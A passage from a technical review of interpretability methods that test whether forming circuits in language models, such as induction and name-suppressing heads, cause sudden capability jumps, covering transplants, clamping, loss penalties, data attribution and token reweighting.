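One head was enough to shift the average preference from the wrong name to the right one at all three model sizes. The smallest model favoured the correct name on 68.7 per cent of prompts, up from 31.7 per cent.

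Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the dip occurred because the mature circuit was already present but too weak. They multiplied the early head's own output by up to 16. In the smallest model, this raised the logit difference only to −0.535, and the wrong name still scored higher on most prompts, so the early head was not a weaker version of the mature one. They conclude that two computations were out of balance because copying the repeated name developed before suppressing it. A separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps supports this order. Its copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

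Other heads seem to account largely for the remaining gap. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered fraction from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent.

The transplant shows that the suppressing head's development could have ended the dip, but other changes could have helped. Quieting the copying heads at step 2,000 also improved the answer, and Dahiya and Blondin found that these heads did much less harm by the time accuracy recovered. To find out how much the recovery depended on the suppressing head, an experimenter could put the head's step-2,000 weights into the step-3,000 checkpoint and see whether the preference for the wrong name returned.

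The closest result comes from the end of training, when replacing the mature head's output with its average lowered the logit difference by 59, 46 and 42 per cent of the gap in the three models, from smallest to largest. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Dahiya and Blondin chose the head with the largest effect. The correct name still had the higher logit on at least 78 per cent of prompts, so the finished models could stay above chance without the head. The models may have depended on it more during the recovery, when fewer of the other helpful heads had developed.

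The transplanted head came from step 143,000, long after the recovery. By then, its direct effect on the repeated name's logit in the smallest model was nearly five times as large as at step 3,000. The 35 per cent therefore measures how much a fully trained head helps an early network, as a share of all the improvement up to the end of training. A transplant from a checkpoint just after the recovery would be better evidence about the recovery itself.

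### What each kind of patch carries with it

An attention pattern, a head's output and a head's weights contain different amounts of the later model's work.

| What moves | Where the later model's influence comes in | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | The head's queries and keys, and every layer that feeds them | The earlier head could already pass on useful information once it attended to the right place |
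| Head's output | The whole head, and every layer that feeds it | The earlier model's remaining layers could already use this output |
| Head's weights | Only the head itself | What the head learned is useful when it runs on the earlier model's own activations |

In the induction circuit, for example, suppose the earlier model has no working previous-token head to write labels such as "after B". If an experimenter installs the induction head's later attention pattern, the head will attend to the right position anyway, because the later model has already done the matching. The patch will succeed, and the earlier model will seem to have lacked only the induction head. If the experimenter transplants the induction head's weights instead, the head will have no labels to match and the patch will fail.

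The results from Baherwani and colleagues support the claim that the earlier models lacked the right attention patterns, but they do not show which components had to change for those patterns to appear. Changes in earlier layers could have redirected a head's attention even if the head's own weights had barely changed.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found such a difference between moving activations and moving weights. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that ask for an answer entirely in capitals. They mainly measured how closely the patched base model's internal state matched a direction associated with following the instruction. Moving activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while moving weights pointed mostly to individual MLP units in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged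 performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little, and restoring the early MLP units recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the MLP units produce the signal and the heads pass it on. A researcher who moved only activations might have credited the wrong components with the change.

Moving weights can have a larger effect than moving activations, even though activations include more of the later model's computation. Dahiya and Blondin also inserted the mature suppressing head's output, computed by the final model on the same prompt, into the early checkpoint. This raised the logit difference by 0.583 at 160 million parameters and 0.752 at 410 million, compared with 1.602 and 2.578 when they transplanted the weights. One possible reason is that the head's output depends on the rest of the network. A transplanted head can respond to the early model's state,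 in which the copying heads are still strongly promoting a repeated name, whereas the inserted output was a response to the final model's state.

### Controls with unrelated heads

Any part of a later checkpoint has had more training, so installing it in an earlier one might help a little regardless of what the part does. Installing it might also disturb the network in a way that happens to favour the right answer. Experimenters can measure both effects by moving unrelated heads in the same way.

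As a control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight random heads, excluding the suppressing head and the 20 heads that most directly promoted the correct name. These eight recovered between −4.7 and 10.7 per cent of the gap (see the table above), despite having eight times as many weights as the suppressing head. Mature weights are therefore unlikely to help in general. The control would be stronger with many random sets per model instead of one, and with heads whose weights had changed as much as the suppressing head's. When they moved outputs, their control was a closer match because they chose a head whose output was about as large as the suppressing head's. It changed the logit difference by only +0.013 at 160 million parameters and by −0.351 at 410 million.

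Moving outputs creates another problem, because a late head's output may already contain the answer. If a head in the later model writes "Mary" just before the final prediction, pasting its output into almost any checkpoint will raise Mary's logit, even if that checkpoint can't do any of the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* includes a control that would detect this. Besides patching an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, the experimenters patched in the circuit's activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. Any remaining improvement had to come from information about the rule, not the particular answer. The same control works between checkpoints. For indirect object identification, the patched activations would come from running the later model on a sentence about two other people.

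### Drift, and why a failed transplant proves little

Barez and colleagues warn that a feature found at one checkpoint does not automatically correspond to a feature at another, because the directions that carry information in the residual stream can change during training. Suppose the earlier model encodes "after B" along one direction and the later model encodes it along another. An induction head transplanted from the later model into the earlier one will read from the later model's direction and miss the label, even though the earlier model encodes it.

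*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) illustrates how large this drift can be. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, a description of one layer's activations explained 91 per cent of their variance at the checkpoint where the experimenters had fitted it. When they carried it between steps 3,000 and 143,000 without adjustment, its explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than guessing the average activation. Fitting a rotation to line up the two checkpoints' directions raised this to +0.73, so much of the apparent change in the layer was a change of directions. In a small transformer trained on an artificial language, a description carried from step 30,000 to step 58,000 still explained at least 90 per cent of the variance without any rotation.

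Neighbouring checkpoints are usually safer because their internal directions have drifted less, provided that they still fall on either side of the jump. Transplanting attention patterns also helps, because they are weights over positions in the text and mean the same thing in both models however much the directions have changed. Dahiya and Blondin's transplant worked across more than 140,000 steps, so drift did not prevent the early model from using the head. Drift may have reduced the effect, in which case a transplant that corrected for it would recover more than 35 per cent. But a fitted correction brings in information from the later model, so the experimenter would need to apply the same correction to unrelated heads as a control.

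A transplant can also fail, even though the circuit caused the jump, because the earlier model lacks a partner that the circuit needs, as in the induction example, or because the experimenter moved only part of the mechanism. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with patching between addition problems within a checkpoint. Simple classifiers could detect from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model whether a column of the sum received a carry. But replacing activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry did not produce the complete expected answer in any of 64 tests. Dalton notes that the model may spread the computation over many places, or that the patch may have targeted the wrong layer or tokens, and that the null result cannot distinguish these explanations.

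A failed transplant is more informative if the same procedure has been shown to work elsewhere. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports copying a base model's weights for six heads, or for a whole attention layer, into its fine-tuned successor. The successor then followed a biasing cue on 81 to 82 per cent of test items, compared with 80 per cent before the change. Copying weights in the other direction did change the base model's behaviour on chat-formatted prompts, so the procedure could have an effect. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning's changes to those heads did not cause the successor's behaviour. Experimenters can also enlarge a failed transplant step by step, first adding components that are likely to work with the circuit and then whole layers. Moving the entire network must recover the whole jump, so the fraction recovered will rise at some point, and the parts that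 raise it are candidates for what was missing.

Enlarging the transplant will not help if the circuit caused the jump by changing what the network could learn next. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, an attention pattern formed during a long plateau and appeared to let the model start storing facts about individuals. Installing that pattern at the start of the plateau would recover almost none of the jump, because the model had not yet learned the facts. To detect this kind of cause, an experimenter has to install the pattern and then continue training.

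## Changing the network during training so that the circuit forms earlier, later or never

In a formation intervention, an experimenter changes training so that the circuit forms earlier, later or not at all, then lets training continue. The transition claim is a comparison between the ordinary run and one in which the circuit did not form at the usual time. A formation intervention tests this claim more directly than ablation or patching does, because the experimenter trains a version of that second run.

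If a circuit's formation causes the jump, and changing the network makes the circuit form 1 billion tokens earlier, the jump should also come about 1 billion tokens earlier. If the circuit never forms and nothing replaces it, the ability should not jump. If the circuit merely forms at the same time as the jump, changing when it forms could leave the timing of the jump unchanged.

A change that slows all learning, such as a lower learning rate, would also delay both the circuit and the jump in capability. The experimenter therefore needs to track an ability that does not depend on the circuit and check that it still improves at its usual time in the same run.

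### Smeared keys

In an ordinary induction circuit, an earlier head has to supply the previous token's identity. Olsson and colleagues built this step into every head. In their "smeared key" architecture, the key at position *j* becomes a mixture of its own key and the previous one:

new *k*ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training adjusts the number α separately for each head, and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When that value is 1, the head is ordinary, and when it is near 0, the head matches each position by the token before it. In "A B C A B ?", the query from the second B then matches the key at C, because the token before C is B. The head can attend to C and copy it without help from another layer.

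Olsson and colleagues trained these models the same way as their ordinary small models. They predicted that one-layer models would now go through the jump. They also expected that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models did gain in-context learning, and two-layer models gained it earlier than usual.

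Olsson and colleagues say the shift also occurs in larger models, but they present smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models, with one run per model. Without repeated runs, readers can't tell how much of the shift in the two-layer model is ordinary variation between seeds. Seed variation is less of a concern for the one-layer result, because that model gained an ability that the ordinary architecture lacks. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

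The one-layer result also helps address the worry that induction heads and the jump had a common cause, namely that the network had just become able to combine heads in different layers. A one-layer model has no second layer of heads to combine, so no mechanism that combines heads across layers can have produced its gain. In a larger ordinary model, such mechanisms could still form alongside induction heads and contribute to the jump. Olsson and colleagues therefore conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large rise in in-context learning, but may not fully explain the rise in larger models.

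Smeared keys also let heads do things other than induction. For example, a head could find the people in a story by attending to words that follow "Mr" or "Mrs", whatever the current token is. Ablating the induction heads in a smeared-key model would show how much of its gain comes from them and how much from other uses of smeared keys.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

A smeared key makes one step of the circuit easy. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied different steps separately to find out which ones delay the jump. They trained two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input showed two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. For example, given "A 0 B 1 A", the answer is 0. The labels changed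 at random between inputs, so the model had to read them from the input.

Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time because the model had learned only to choose between the two labels in the input. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

Clamping overwrites chosen activations at every training step with the values that a perfect component would produce. Unlike in patching, the rest of the network adapts to these values as it trains.

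Singh and colleagues use a toy model to explain why supplying a component might shorten the plateau. The toy model has to learn three vectors, but only their product affects the loss. A version with three single numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, whose product should be 1, shows the same behaviour. The loss is ½(1 − *xyz*)², and gradient descent changes *x* at the rate

*yz*(1 − *xyz*).

If *y* and *z* are both 0.01, *x* initially grows at about one ten-thousandth of the rate it would if both were 1. None of the three numbers can grow quickly until the others have grown. If all three start at 0.01 and are trained, their product takes about 99 units of time to reach one half. It takes 4.6 units if the experimenter fixes one of them at 1, and 0.7 if two are fixed at 1. With two fixed, the plateau disappears and the loss falls fastest at the start.

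Singh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the transformer, concentrating on a circuit with a single induction head:

| What the experimenters supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Nearly the whole circuit | Much as before |
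| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smoothly |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly, with no plateau |

They infer that the jump comes from three interacting subcircuits: one that carries each token's identity to the next position, one that matches the current token against those identities, and one that copies the label to the output. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. The second row also shows that supplying a recognisable part of a circuit may hardly affect the jump. An experimenter who clamped only the previous-token head's attention pattern might have wrongly concluded that the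 previous-token step did not matter.

A clamped run shows how quickly one part of the circuit can form when the other parts already work, which they did not in the ordinary run. Singh and colleagues also tested checkpoints from ordinary training, supplying perfect matching only during the test. Copying appeared abruptly across these checkpoints, but it developed smoothly when they supplied matching throughout training. The clamped curve therefore does not show how copying developed in the ordinary model.

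### Several induction heads that add up

All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. In the finished network, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Keeping only the strongest head also left accuracy at about 98 per cent. The heads' contributions are additive, and the seven weaker heads together can replace the strongest.

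To test whether the network needed several heads to learn the task, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but the jump came later than in the full network, and at a different time for each head.

If one induction head is blocked, others can still cause the ability to jump, so a jump after blocking a single head does not refute a claim about induction heads as a group. To test that claim, the experimenter has to block the whole group, or at least measure how much the jump is delayed.

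When each head formed also depended on the other heads. The strongest head in the full network was the quickest to learn alone, but the second strongest, which had also emerged second, was the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the strongest head may have helped the second strongest form sooner. When a head forms in an ordinary run therefore does not reliably predict when it would form if the experimenter blocked the others.

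### Suppressing syntactic attention

Clamping dictates what a component does. A gentler method adds a term to the training loss that rewards or punishes an internal pattern and leaves the network to find its own way of complying. Chen and colleagues did this to test whether BERT needs syntactic attention, which had risen shortly before grammatical ability in their ordinary runs. They used

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(*i*, *j*),

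where the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. An automatic parser identified the linked words in the training text.

The results below were measured after 100,000 steps and averaged over three seeds. BLiMP tests grammar, and chance is 0.50. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks.

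| Training | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention removed the clear break in the grammar curve, as expected if the transition caused the jump. But the suppressed models still scored 0.67, keeping about 70 per cent of the ordinary models' margin over chance. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability, but acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of it. The results better fit the narrower claim that syntactic attention accounts for the sudden rise and part of the final score. The 0.07 difference between the ordinary and suppressed models' scores is only about twice its standard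 error, although it passed their significance test.

Suppressing syntactic attention made the models worse in general, so their lower score on BLiMP, the grammar test, might be a result of broader damage. However, the promoted models had worse prediction loss and GLUE scores than the suppressed models, and their BLiMP score did not fall. Poor prediction loss is therefore not enough to explain the suppressed models' lower BLiMP score. The control is imperfect, because promoting syntactic attention could have harmed grammar through its general effects and offset that harm through its specific effect.

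Varying the length of the suppression gives evidence about timing. Brief suppression made syntactic attention rise sooner and higher. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise, and eventually prevented it. Chen and colleagues report that grammatical ability began to rise after syntactic attention did, however they shifted the timing of syntactic attention. This consistent order is weaker evidence than both rises shifting by the same amount would be, but it would not be expected if syntactic attention were unrelated to grammatical ability.

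In the promoted runs, grammar began to improve while syntactic attention was still rising, whereas in ordinary runs it began to improve only after syntactic attention had levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold for the jump to happen.

The penalty also made the loss begin to drop earlier than in ordinary training, at about 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a competing strategy that relies on the meaning of more distant words. With the penalty, nearby words no longer received most of the attention. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the models might have lost grammar because they relied less on nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that a related factor could be responsible, but think this unlikely to change the broad conclusion because their penalty targets syntactic structure.

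### Biasing attention towards the right positions

On artificial tasks, an experimenter can know exactly where a model should attend, and can push its attention towards or away from that pattern by a chosen amount. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one head to read 16 numbers and write 16 more. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of the input at the same position and the input before it, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For inputs beginning 5, 9, 12, the outputs begin 5, 14, 4.

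The loss stayed on a plateau before dropping suddenly. Meanwhile, the share of attention on the correct inputs rose gradually, and part of that rise came while the loss was still nearly flat. To test whether attention was holding the model back, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant *c* during training:

- With *c* = 10 from the start, the model learned sooner.
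- With *c* = 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer.
- When they introduced values of *c* above 1 at step 25, 50 or 75 of an ordinary run, learning also sped up.

The response in both directions is good evidence that attention affects the timing. The late starts are especially useful because the altered and ordinary runs have the same training history up to the change, whereas the smeared-key models differ from ordinary models from the first step.

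Gopalani and Hu then gave a new model the finished model's embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the weights that determine its attention pattern, held these fixed, and trained the rest from random values. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead supplied the finished MLP, or the finished embeddings and output layer, so the effect probably depends on which components are supplied.

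The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. A finished MLP reads information along particular directions, and a new attention layer may be slow to learn to write along them. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect when they fixed the first layer at its finished weights. The second layer learned much faster if those weights came from a run with the same starting weights than if they came from another seed, even though the first layer worked in every case. This is why they clamped activations instead. A finished MLP could therefore fail to remove the plateau because the new attention layer is incompatible with it, even if learning the MLP's function were also slow.

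Multiplying the correct attention by 10 redirects attention, but it can also strengthen the training signal. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, in which the weights at different positions do not have to add up to 1, so enlarging some of them makes the head's whole output larger.

Baherwani and colleagues, who had patched attention patterns in Pythia without further training, used a bias that avoided this side effect. For two tasks, they added a constant to the correct positions' attention scores before the softmax, so the weights still summed to 1 and attention to other positions fell.

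In the linear-map task, the model sees a row of random bits and has to produce a second row. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and the model has to learn which input bits count. With 16 input bits, eight of which mattered for each output bit, an ordinary transformer had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while training with the bias converged in under 1,000.

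The other task used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no ordinary model made progress in 10,000 steps. When attention was biased towards those three cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

These results support the claim that finding the right positions was the slow part. For each output bit in the harder linear-map task, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight inputs from 16, and the bias supplies the right choice. The model still has to learn to compute whether the number of 1s among them is odd, but this evidently takes much less training. In an ordinary run on an easier version with three relevant inputs, the loss on one output bit dropped as two heads shifted their attention to that bit's inputs, so the unassisted model seems to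 have overcome the same obstacle.

The right positions in these tasks are the same for every input, whereas an induction head has to find a position that depends on the tokens. Baherwani and colleagues caution that input-dependent patterns may behave differently, so a bias that removes the plateau in these tasks is only indirect evidence about induction heads in language models.

### Separating the circuit from the side effects

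Each of these changes could affect the ability without acting through the circuit. Singh and colleagues found a clear example when they clamped attention to the previous token. Clamping one or a few first-layer heads made little difference, but clamping all eight severely slowed learning. They suspect that the clamp stopped some of those heads from helping with copying, as they normally would. An experimenter who had only tried clamping all eight might have concluded that previous-token attention hinders induction.

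A sham intervention helps to measure such effects. It changes the network in the same way and by the same amount, but does not help or hinder the proposed circuit. These are possible shams for the four kinds of experiment:

| Intervention | Another route to the result | Possible sham |
|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys | Heads use the previous token for purposes other than induction | In a one-layer model, mix in the key from two positions back |
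| Clamping a previous-token head | The head can no longer do another job | Clamp the same head to attend two positions back |
| Penalising syntactic attention | Heads make less use of nearby words | Penalise unlinked words the same distance apart |
| Biasing attention | The head's output becomes larger | Apply the same bias to an equal number of wrong positions |

A sham version of smeared keys could mix in the key from two positions back rather than one. In "A B C A B ?", this would lead the head from the final B to the second A instead of to C. Like smeared keys, the sham adds one parameter per head and mixes keys, but a one-layer model cannot use it to complete the pattern. If that model's in-context learning score also jumped, induction would not be needed to explain the smeared-key result. The sham would be a weaker control in a two-layer model, because an earlier head could put the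 previous token into the query and make a different form of induction possible.

The experimenter also has to define what makes a real and a sham intervention equal in size. For a penalty, they could choose λ so that both versions initially change the weights by the same amount per step, or so that both cause the same rise in loss on unrelated text. Suppose the real penalty lowers the grammar score by 0.07 and a matched sham lowers it by 0.05. Only 0.02 of the drop is then specific to syntactic attention. The experimenter should also keep an unaltered run, because a sham can itself harm performance. For instance, biasing attention towards wrong positions misleads the model, which would make the correct bias look better by comparison.

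Several interventions with different side effects narrow the explanation further. Suppose smeared keys make the induction circuit form 1 billion tokens earlier, clamping a previous-token head makes it form 1.5 billion earlier, and a penalty on induction attention delays it by 2 billion. If the jump shifts with the circuit by about the same amount each time, a rival explanation would require three side effects that each happen to match the circuit's shift. If the jump follows the circuit under smeared keys but stays in place under the penalty, the smeared keys may have moved the jump by another route, or the penalised model may have built a substitute for the circuit. Ablating candidate mechanisms in the penalised run would help to distinguish these possibilities.

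A second intervention adds little evidence against a side effect that it shares with the first. Only one of the two attention biases enlarges the head's output, so getting the same result from both makes the larger output a less likely explanation. But both biases direct attention to particular positions, so their agreement does not show how a model would have found those positions without help.

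### What happened in the ordinary run

An architecture that makes a circuit easy to form shows that the circuit can produce a jump, but an ordinary model may have reached the same ability in another way. Suppose the in-context learning score rises by 0.25 nats in both a smeared-key model and an ordinary model. In the ordinary model, induction heads might account for 0.15 nats and other mechanisms for 0.10, and comparing the two models' total gains would not reveal this split.

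Preventing the circuit from forming in the ordinary architecture is a closer test. Barez and colleagues describe the general design as a forked run, in which several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. For induction heads, an experimenter could start from a checkpoint just before the jump. One continuation would block previous-token information from entering the later heads' keys, without blocking it from their queries and values. A second would see the same data in the same order with nothing blocked, and a third would block an equal amount of unrelated information.

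If the score rises by 0.25 nats in the unblocked run, 0.24 in the sham run and 0.10 in the blocked run, the blocked information accounts for about 0.14 nats of the rise within that window. Continuing all three runs well past the usual window would show whether the blocked model catches up.

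## Changing the training data so that the circuit forms earlier, later or never

An experimenter can also change when a circuit forms, or prevent it from forming, by changing the training data. The experimenter doesn't alter the architecture or overwrite activations, so the circuit forms, or fails to form, through ordinary training. But a network learns many things from any piece of text, so text that helps the circuit form may also improve the capability independently of the circuit.

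### Finding the text that builds a head

An influence function estimates how much a chosen quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. The quantity can be a score for a single attention head. For a network with only one weight, the calculation is short. At the end of training the average loss is at a minimum, so its slope is zero. Giving one example an extra weight ε adds ε*g* to the slope, where *g* is the slope of the loss on that example. The network's weight then moves by −ε*g*/*h*, where *h* is the curvature of the average loss, and the slope is zero again. If the head's score has slope *s*, the score changes by

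−ε × *s* × *g* / *h*.

With *s* = 2, *g* = −3 and *h* = 6, the change equals ε. Repeating one example in a set of a million gives an ε of one millionth, so repeating 100,000 such examples would raise the head's score by about 0.1 if their effects add up. In a real network, *s* and *g* are lists with one entry per weight, and *h* is a table of curvatures so large that researchers must approximate it.

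*Mechanistic Data Attribution* applies this to induction heads in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. The chosen quantity is how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the token it should copy, measured on repeated random strings. The researchers counted only influence that acts through the head's own weights, which excludes any help a sample gives to previous-token heads. They scored every training sample from the steps in which the head formed, about a million samples for the smallest model. The highest-scoring samples were highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

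The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is untrue while a circuit is forming. Its rankings are therefore only predictions, and the way to test them is to retrain the model on altered data.

### Deleting and repeating influential samples

The researchers retrained each model through the formation window in two ways. In one, they ignored the training signal from the most influential samples, about 10 per cent of those in the window. In the other, they inserted extra copies of the most influential samples, also about 10 per cent (12 per cent in the largest model), shortly before the head normally formed. As controls, they deleted or inserted the same number of random samples.

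Deleting the influential samples delayed or weakened the induction head, and repeating them made it form sooner. The random changes had little effect. In both cases, the in-context learning score, measured on Wikipedia text, moved in the same direction as the head's score. Wikipedia text looks nothing like XML or database rows, so the models had evidently learned something more general than those formats.

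The altered runs eventually reached similar head scores, so the influential samples affected when the head formed more than whether it formed. In the smallest model, the head's score still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored far more data, a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. Influential samples were spread evenly over the window, and samples from early, middle and late steps worked about equally well when swapped into the same 100 steps. These results make it unlikely that an unusual stretch of text triggers the transition, which was one worry about Olsson and colleagues' models.

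The researchers also tested whether any repetitive text would strengthen the head as much as the chosen samples did. They built a control set with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as the chosen samples, and with similar entropy (a measure of how varied the tokens are) and subject matter. Inserting this set strengthened the head less. The ranking therefore reflects more than short repeats, but the comparison used the head's score, so it doesn't show how the data changed in-context learning.

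One head's score can also misrepresent the whole circuit. In the 14-million-parameter model, most heads' scores shifted in the same direction after a data change, by at most about 0.1. At 160 million parameters, some induction heads weakened while others strengthened, and one head's score fell by 0.26. An experimenter who tracked only that head would have overestimated how much the circuit had weakened.

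### Reweighting single tokens

Deleting whole samples is imprecise, because ordinary text contains repetition almost everywhere. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead changed how much each token counted in the loss. Their model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs.

They began with a trained model and estimated how each head would respond if a given token in its context counted slightly more. The response they measured was a change in the head's slack, meaning how far its weights can vary without raising the loss much. This gives a table with a row for each head and a column for each token. If χ is the table, *dh* is a small change to the data and *dμ* is the resulting change in the heads, then

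*dμ* = χ *dh*.

Solving the equation in reverse gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the heads. A standard decomposition splits the table into pairs, each linking a pattern across heads with a pattern across tokens. The second-strongest pair separates the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads, and tokens that continue a repeated sequence from most other tokens. Giving those tokens more weight in training should therefore strengthen the circuit, and giving them less should weaken it.

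In practice, every token received a score on this pattern. Tokens scoring below −2, which were mostly continuations of repeats, had their loss multiplied by a number *a*. Tokens scoring above 0 kept their normal weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight. With *a* = 4, for example, a token scoring −1 counted 2.5 times. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each setting:

| Multiplier *a* | Effect on induction heads |
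|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed sooner and more strongly |
| 4 | Formed sooner and more strongly, often three |

This is good evidence that the weighting controls the circuit. It shows much less about what the circuit does, because Wang and Murfet did not measure in-context learning. Apart from the heads and their responses to data, they measured only overall loss on the original text. That loss was lowest with ordinary training and highest when *a* was 0. The models with *a* = 0 had little training on predicting repeated text, so they would do badly on it whether or not the circuit normally handles it.

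The "Repress" setting also weakened previous-token heads along with induction heads, and it changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. None of the four settings reweighted an equal share of unrelated tokens as a control, so it is unclear how much of this change would result from reweighting any tokens.

Another experiment in *Patterning* shows that a data change can produce the predicted result for a different reason than the one predicted. Transformers learned to judge strings of brackets, and two rules fitted the training data: accept properly nested strings, or accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet added strings meant to make the equal-count solution more complex, so that training would favour nesting. More models did learn nesting, but when the researchers measured complexity, they found that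 the new strings had made both solutions simpler, the nesting one much more than the equal-count one. Without that measurement, the result would have seemed to confirm their reasoning.

### Why the data could be a common cause

The same problem affects the link between induction heads and in-context learning. Training on repetitive text produces induction heads, but it may also teach a network other ways to use context. For example, a word that has appeared once in a document is more likely to appear again, whatever comes before it. A head can exploit this by raising the probability of every token seen so far, without matching any sequence. Deleting repetitive samples would then slow the development of both this behavior and the induction heads, and the in-context learning score would fall even if induction contributed nothing to it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* calls its result direct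 causal evidence but acknowledges that there could still be hidden confounders.

Random deletions do not remove this confound, because random samples contain less of the repetition that teaches both things. A better design is to apply the same data change to two networks, an ordinary one and one with the induction circuit blocked. The table gives invented in-context learning scores, in nats, at a fixed checkpoint within the usual window.

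| Condition | Ordinary data | Influential samples deleted | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit free to form | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Circuit blocked, if the data act through it | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Circuit blocked, if the data act by another route | 0.28 | 0.18 | −0.10 |

If the deletion no longer changes the score once the circuit is blocked, the data probably affected the score through the circuit. If the deletion changes the score just as much, the effect does not depend on the circuit. An intermediate result would suggest that the data affects the score both through the circuit and in other ways. Researchers have to make the comparison during the window because the runs later converge.

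The reverse experiment deletes the repetitive samples but makes the circuit easy to form by other means, such as smeared keys. If the in-context learning score recovers along with the induction heads, deleting the samples probably lowered the score by delaying the heads or preventing them from forming.

A third approach uses artificial text to separate learning induction from learning to expect earlier tokens to recur. Induction helps predict the repeat in "K Q Z M K Q Z M". The string "K Q Z M Z K M Q" repeats the same four tokens, but never with the same token following as before, so an induction head would predict wrongly while expecting earlier tokens to recur would still help. If inserting either kind of string raised the in-context learning score equally, induction would not be needed to explain the gain. Producing such text is practical, since in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* a language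 model turned the patterns in influential samples into short programs that generate new samples. Inserting the programs' output raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent across the four model sizes.

Blocking the circuit is the hardest part of these designs. The researchers behind *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a study that first appeared in 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tried several ways of doing it while leaving the data alone:

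- They penalised the induction attention pattern on artificial repeated strings. The model avoided the pattern on those strings and kept copying in natural text.
- They penalised the pattern on the training text itself. The heads' prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random strings, by attending one position away from the usual target and reading the information there.
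- They reset any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters responded by growing about three times as many induction heads as usual.
- They also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, and training stalled.

To show that a block has worked, an experimenter therefore has to check both that the prefix-matching score is low and that the model can no longer copy.

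### Training without a copying signal

After these failures, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* removed the reward for copying instead. Its method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could predict. If "the cat" appears twice in a text, the model still reads the second "cat" but gets no training signal for predicting it. Hapax keeps the loss on single repeated tokens, since induction cannot predict the first token of a repeated sequence.

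The main comparison used two models with a billion parameters each, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax training left 31.7 per cent of these tokens out of the loss. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model completed repeated random strings with 93.7 per cent accuracy and the Hapax model with 13.3 per cent. A control model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out reached 93.5 per cent, so the drop in accuracy came from which tokens were left out, not how many. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was still 66 per cent below the ordinary model's, but the suppression was incomplete, as one head had climbed gradually over 1,800 steps to a prefix-matching score above 0.8.

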